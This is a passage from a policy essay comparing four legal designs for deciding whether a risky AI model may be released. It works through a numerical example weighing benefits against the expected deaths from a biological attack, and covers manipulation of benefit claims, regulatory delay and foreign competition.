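Suppose a developer wants to release a model that would bring benefits worth $2 billion a year but raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 1,000. At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. Limiting the biology functions to vetted laboratories would cut the added chance to 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss to $100 million, but it would cut the benefits to $1.7 billion. The risk limit is an added chance of 1 in 5,000 a year.

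| Design | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full defence | Do the benefits exceed the expected loss? | General release |
| One factor | Is the release reasonable overall? | Depends on the regulator |
| Risk limit | Is the added chance at most 1 in 5,000? | Restricted release only |
| Two stages | Is the risk too high, and if so, which remedy costs least? | Restricted release, perhaps with exceptions |

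The full defence leaves a net benefit of $1 billion, compared with $1.6 billion for the restricted release. Canada's wording would have avoided this mistake, because only the $300 million of benefits lost to the restriction would have counted against the $1 billion of harm.

Under a full defence, the law never gives up a large benefit to prevent a smaller harm, and the developer has to produce figures. But this design is the most open to manipulation. If the true benefits were only $800 million, a developer that claimed $2 billion would get approval for a release that did more harm than good. The defence also sets no limit on how much risk benefits can excuse. Benefits of $20 billion a year would excuse a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the attack, and the people who might die would have no further argument against the release.

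A regulator that treated benefits as one factor could give extra weight to third parties, or distrust a figure based on the developer's own survey. This flexibility is valuable when the evidence is poor, but it makes decisions hard to predict and easy to influence. Companies that lose can also challenge every step of the reasoning in court, as the asbestos industry did, and the regulator may then stop trying to regulate.

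Under the risk limit, a developer gains nothing by exaggerating the benefits. But the limit would also keep an equally dangerous model with $50 billion of medical benefits off the market if no restricted version were possible. The limit also requires a precise estimate of the risk. If experts put the added risk anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, they can't tell whether the model meets the limit of 1 in 5,000, and the developer would focus on defending the lowest estimate. The regulator could respond by adding a safety margin, as the European code requires, or by limiting abilities it can test directly.

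The two-stage design protects people about as well as the limit in this example, and it makes better use of the information about benefits. The regulator could, for instance, let public health agencies use the biology functions under supervision. Inflated claims about benefits could still lead to an exception, but they couldn't change the finding that general release is too dangerous. A regulator could still underestimate the danger at the first stage. Slowness is another serious weakness. The EPA has up to three and a half years to assess an existing chemical and normally needs about two more to write the rule, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. An AI regulator would need something closer to the 90-day procedure for new chemicals, with staff who understood the models well enough to meet the deadline.

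Foreign competition creates a problem for any law that can stop a release. Stratfor argues that limiting American models could help Chinese competitors develop and sell theirs. If a foreign developer offered an equally capable model for anyone to download six months later, restricting the American model until then would still be worthwhile in the example, because it would avoid $450 million of expected losses and cost $150 million of benefits. After that, the restriction might cost American users $300 million a year and stop few attackers, who could use the foreign model instead.

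The two-stage design could handle this by relaxing the restriction once it no longer protected anyone, but that risks the race to the bottom described earlier. California's definition of catastrophic risk avoids that race because it doesn't depend on what other AI models can do, but a release ban based on it would keep blocking a model even when doing so no longer protected anyone.
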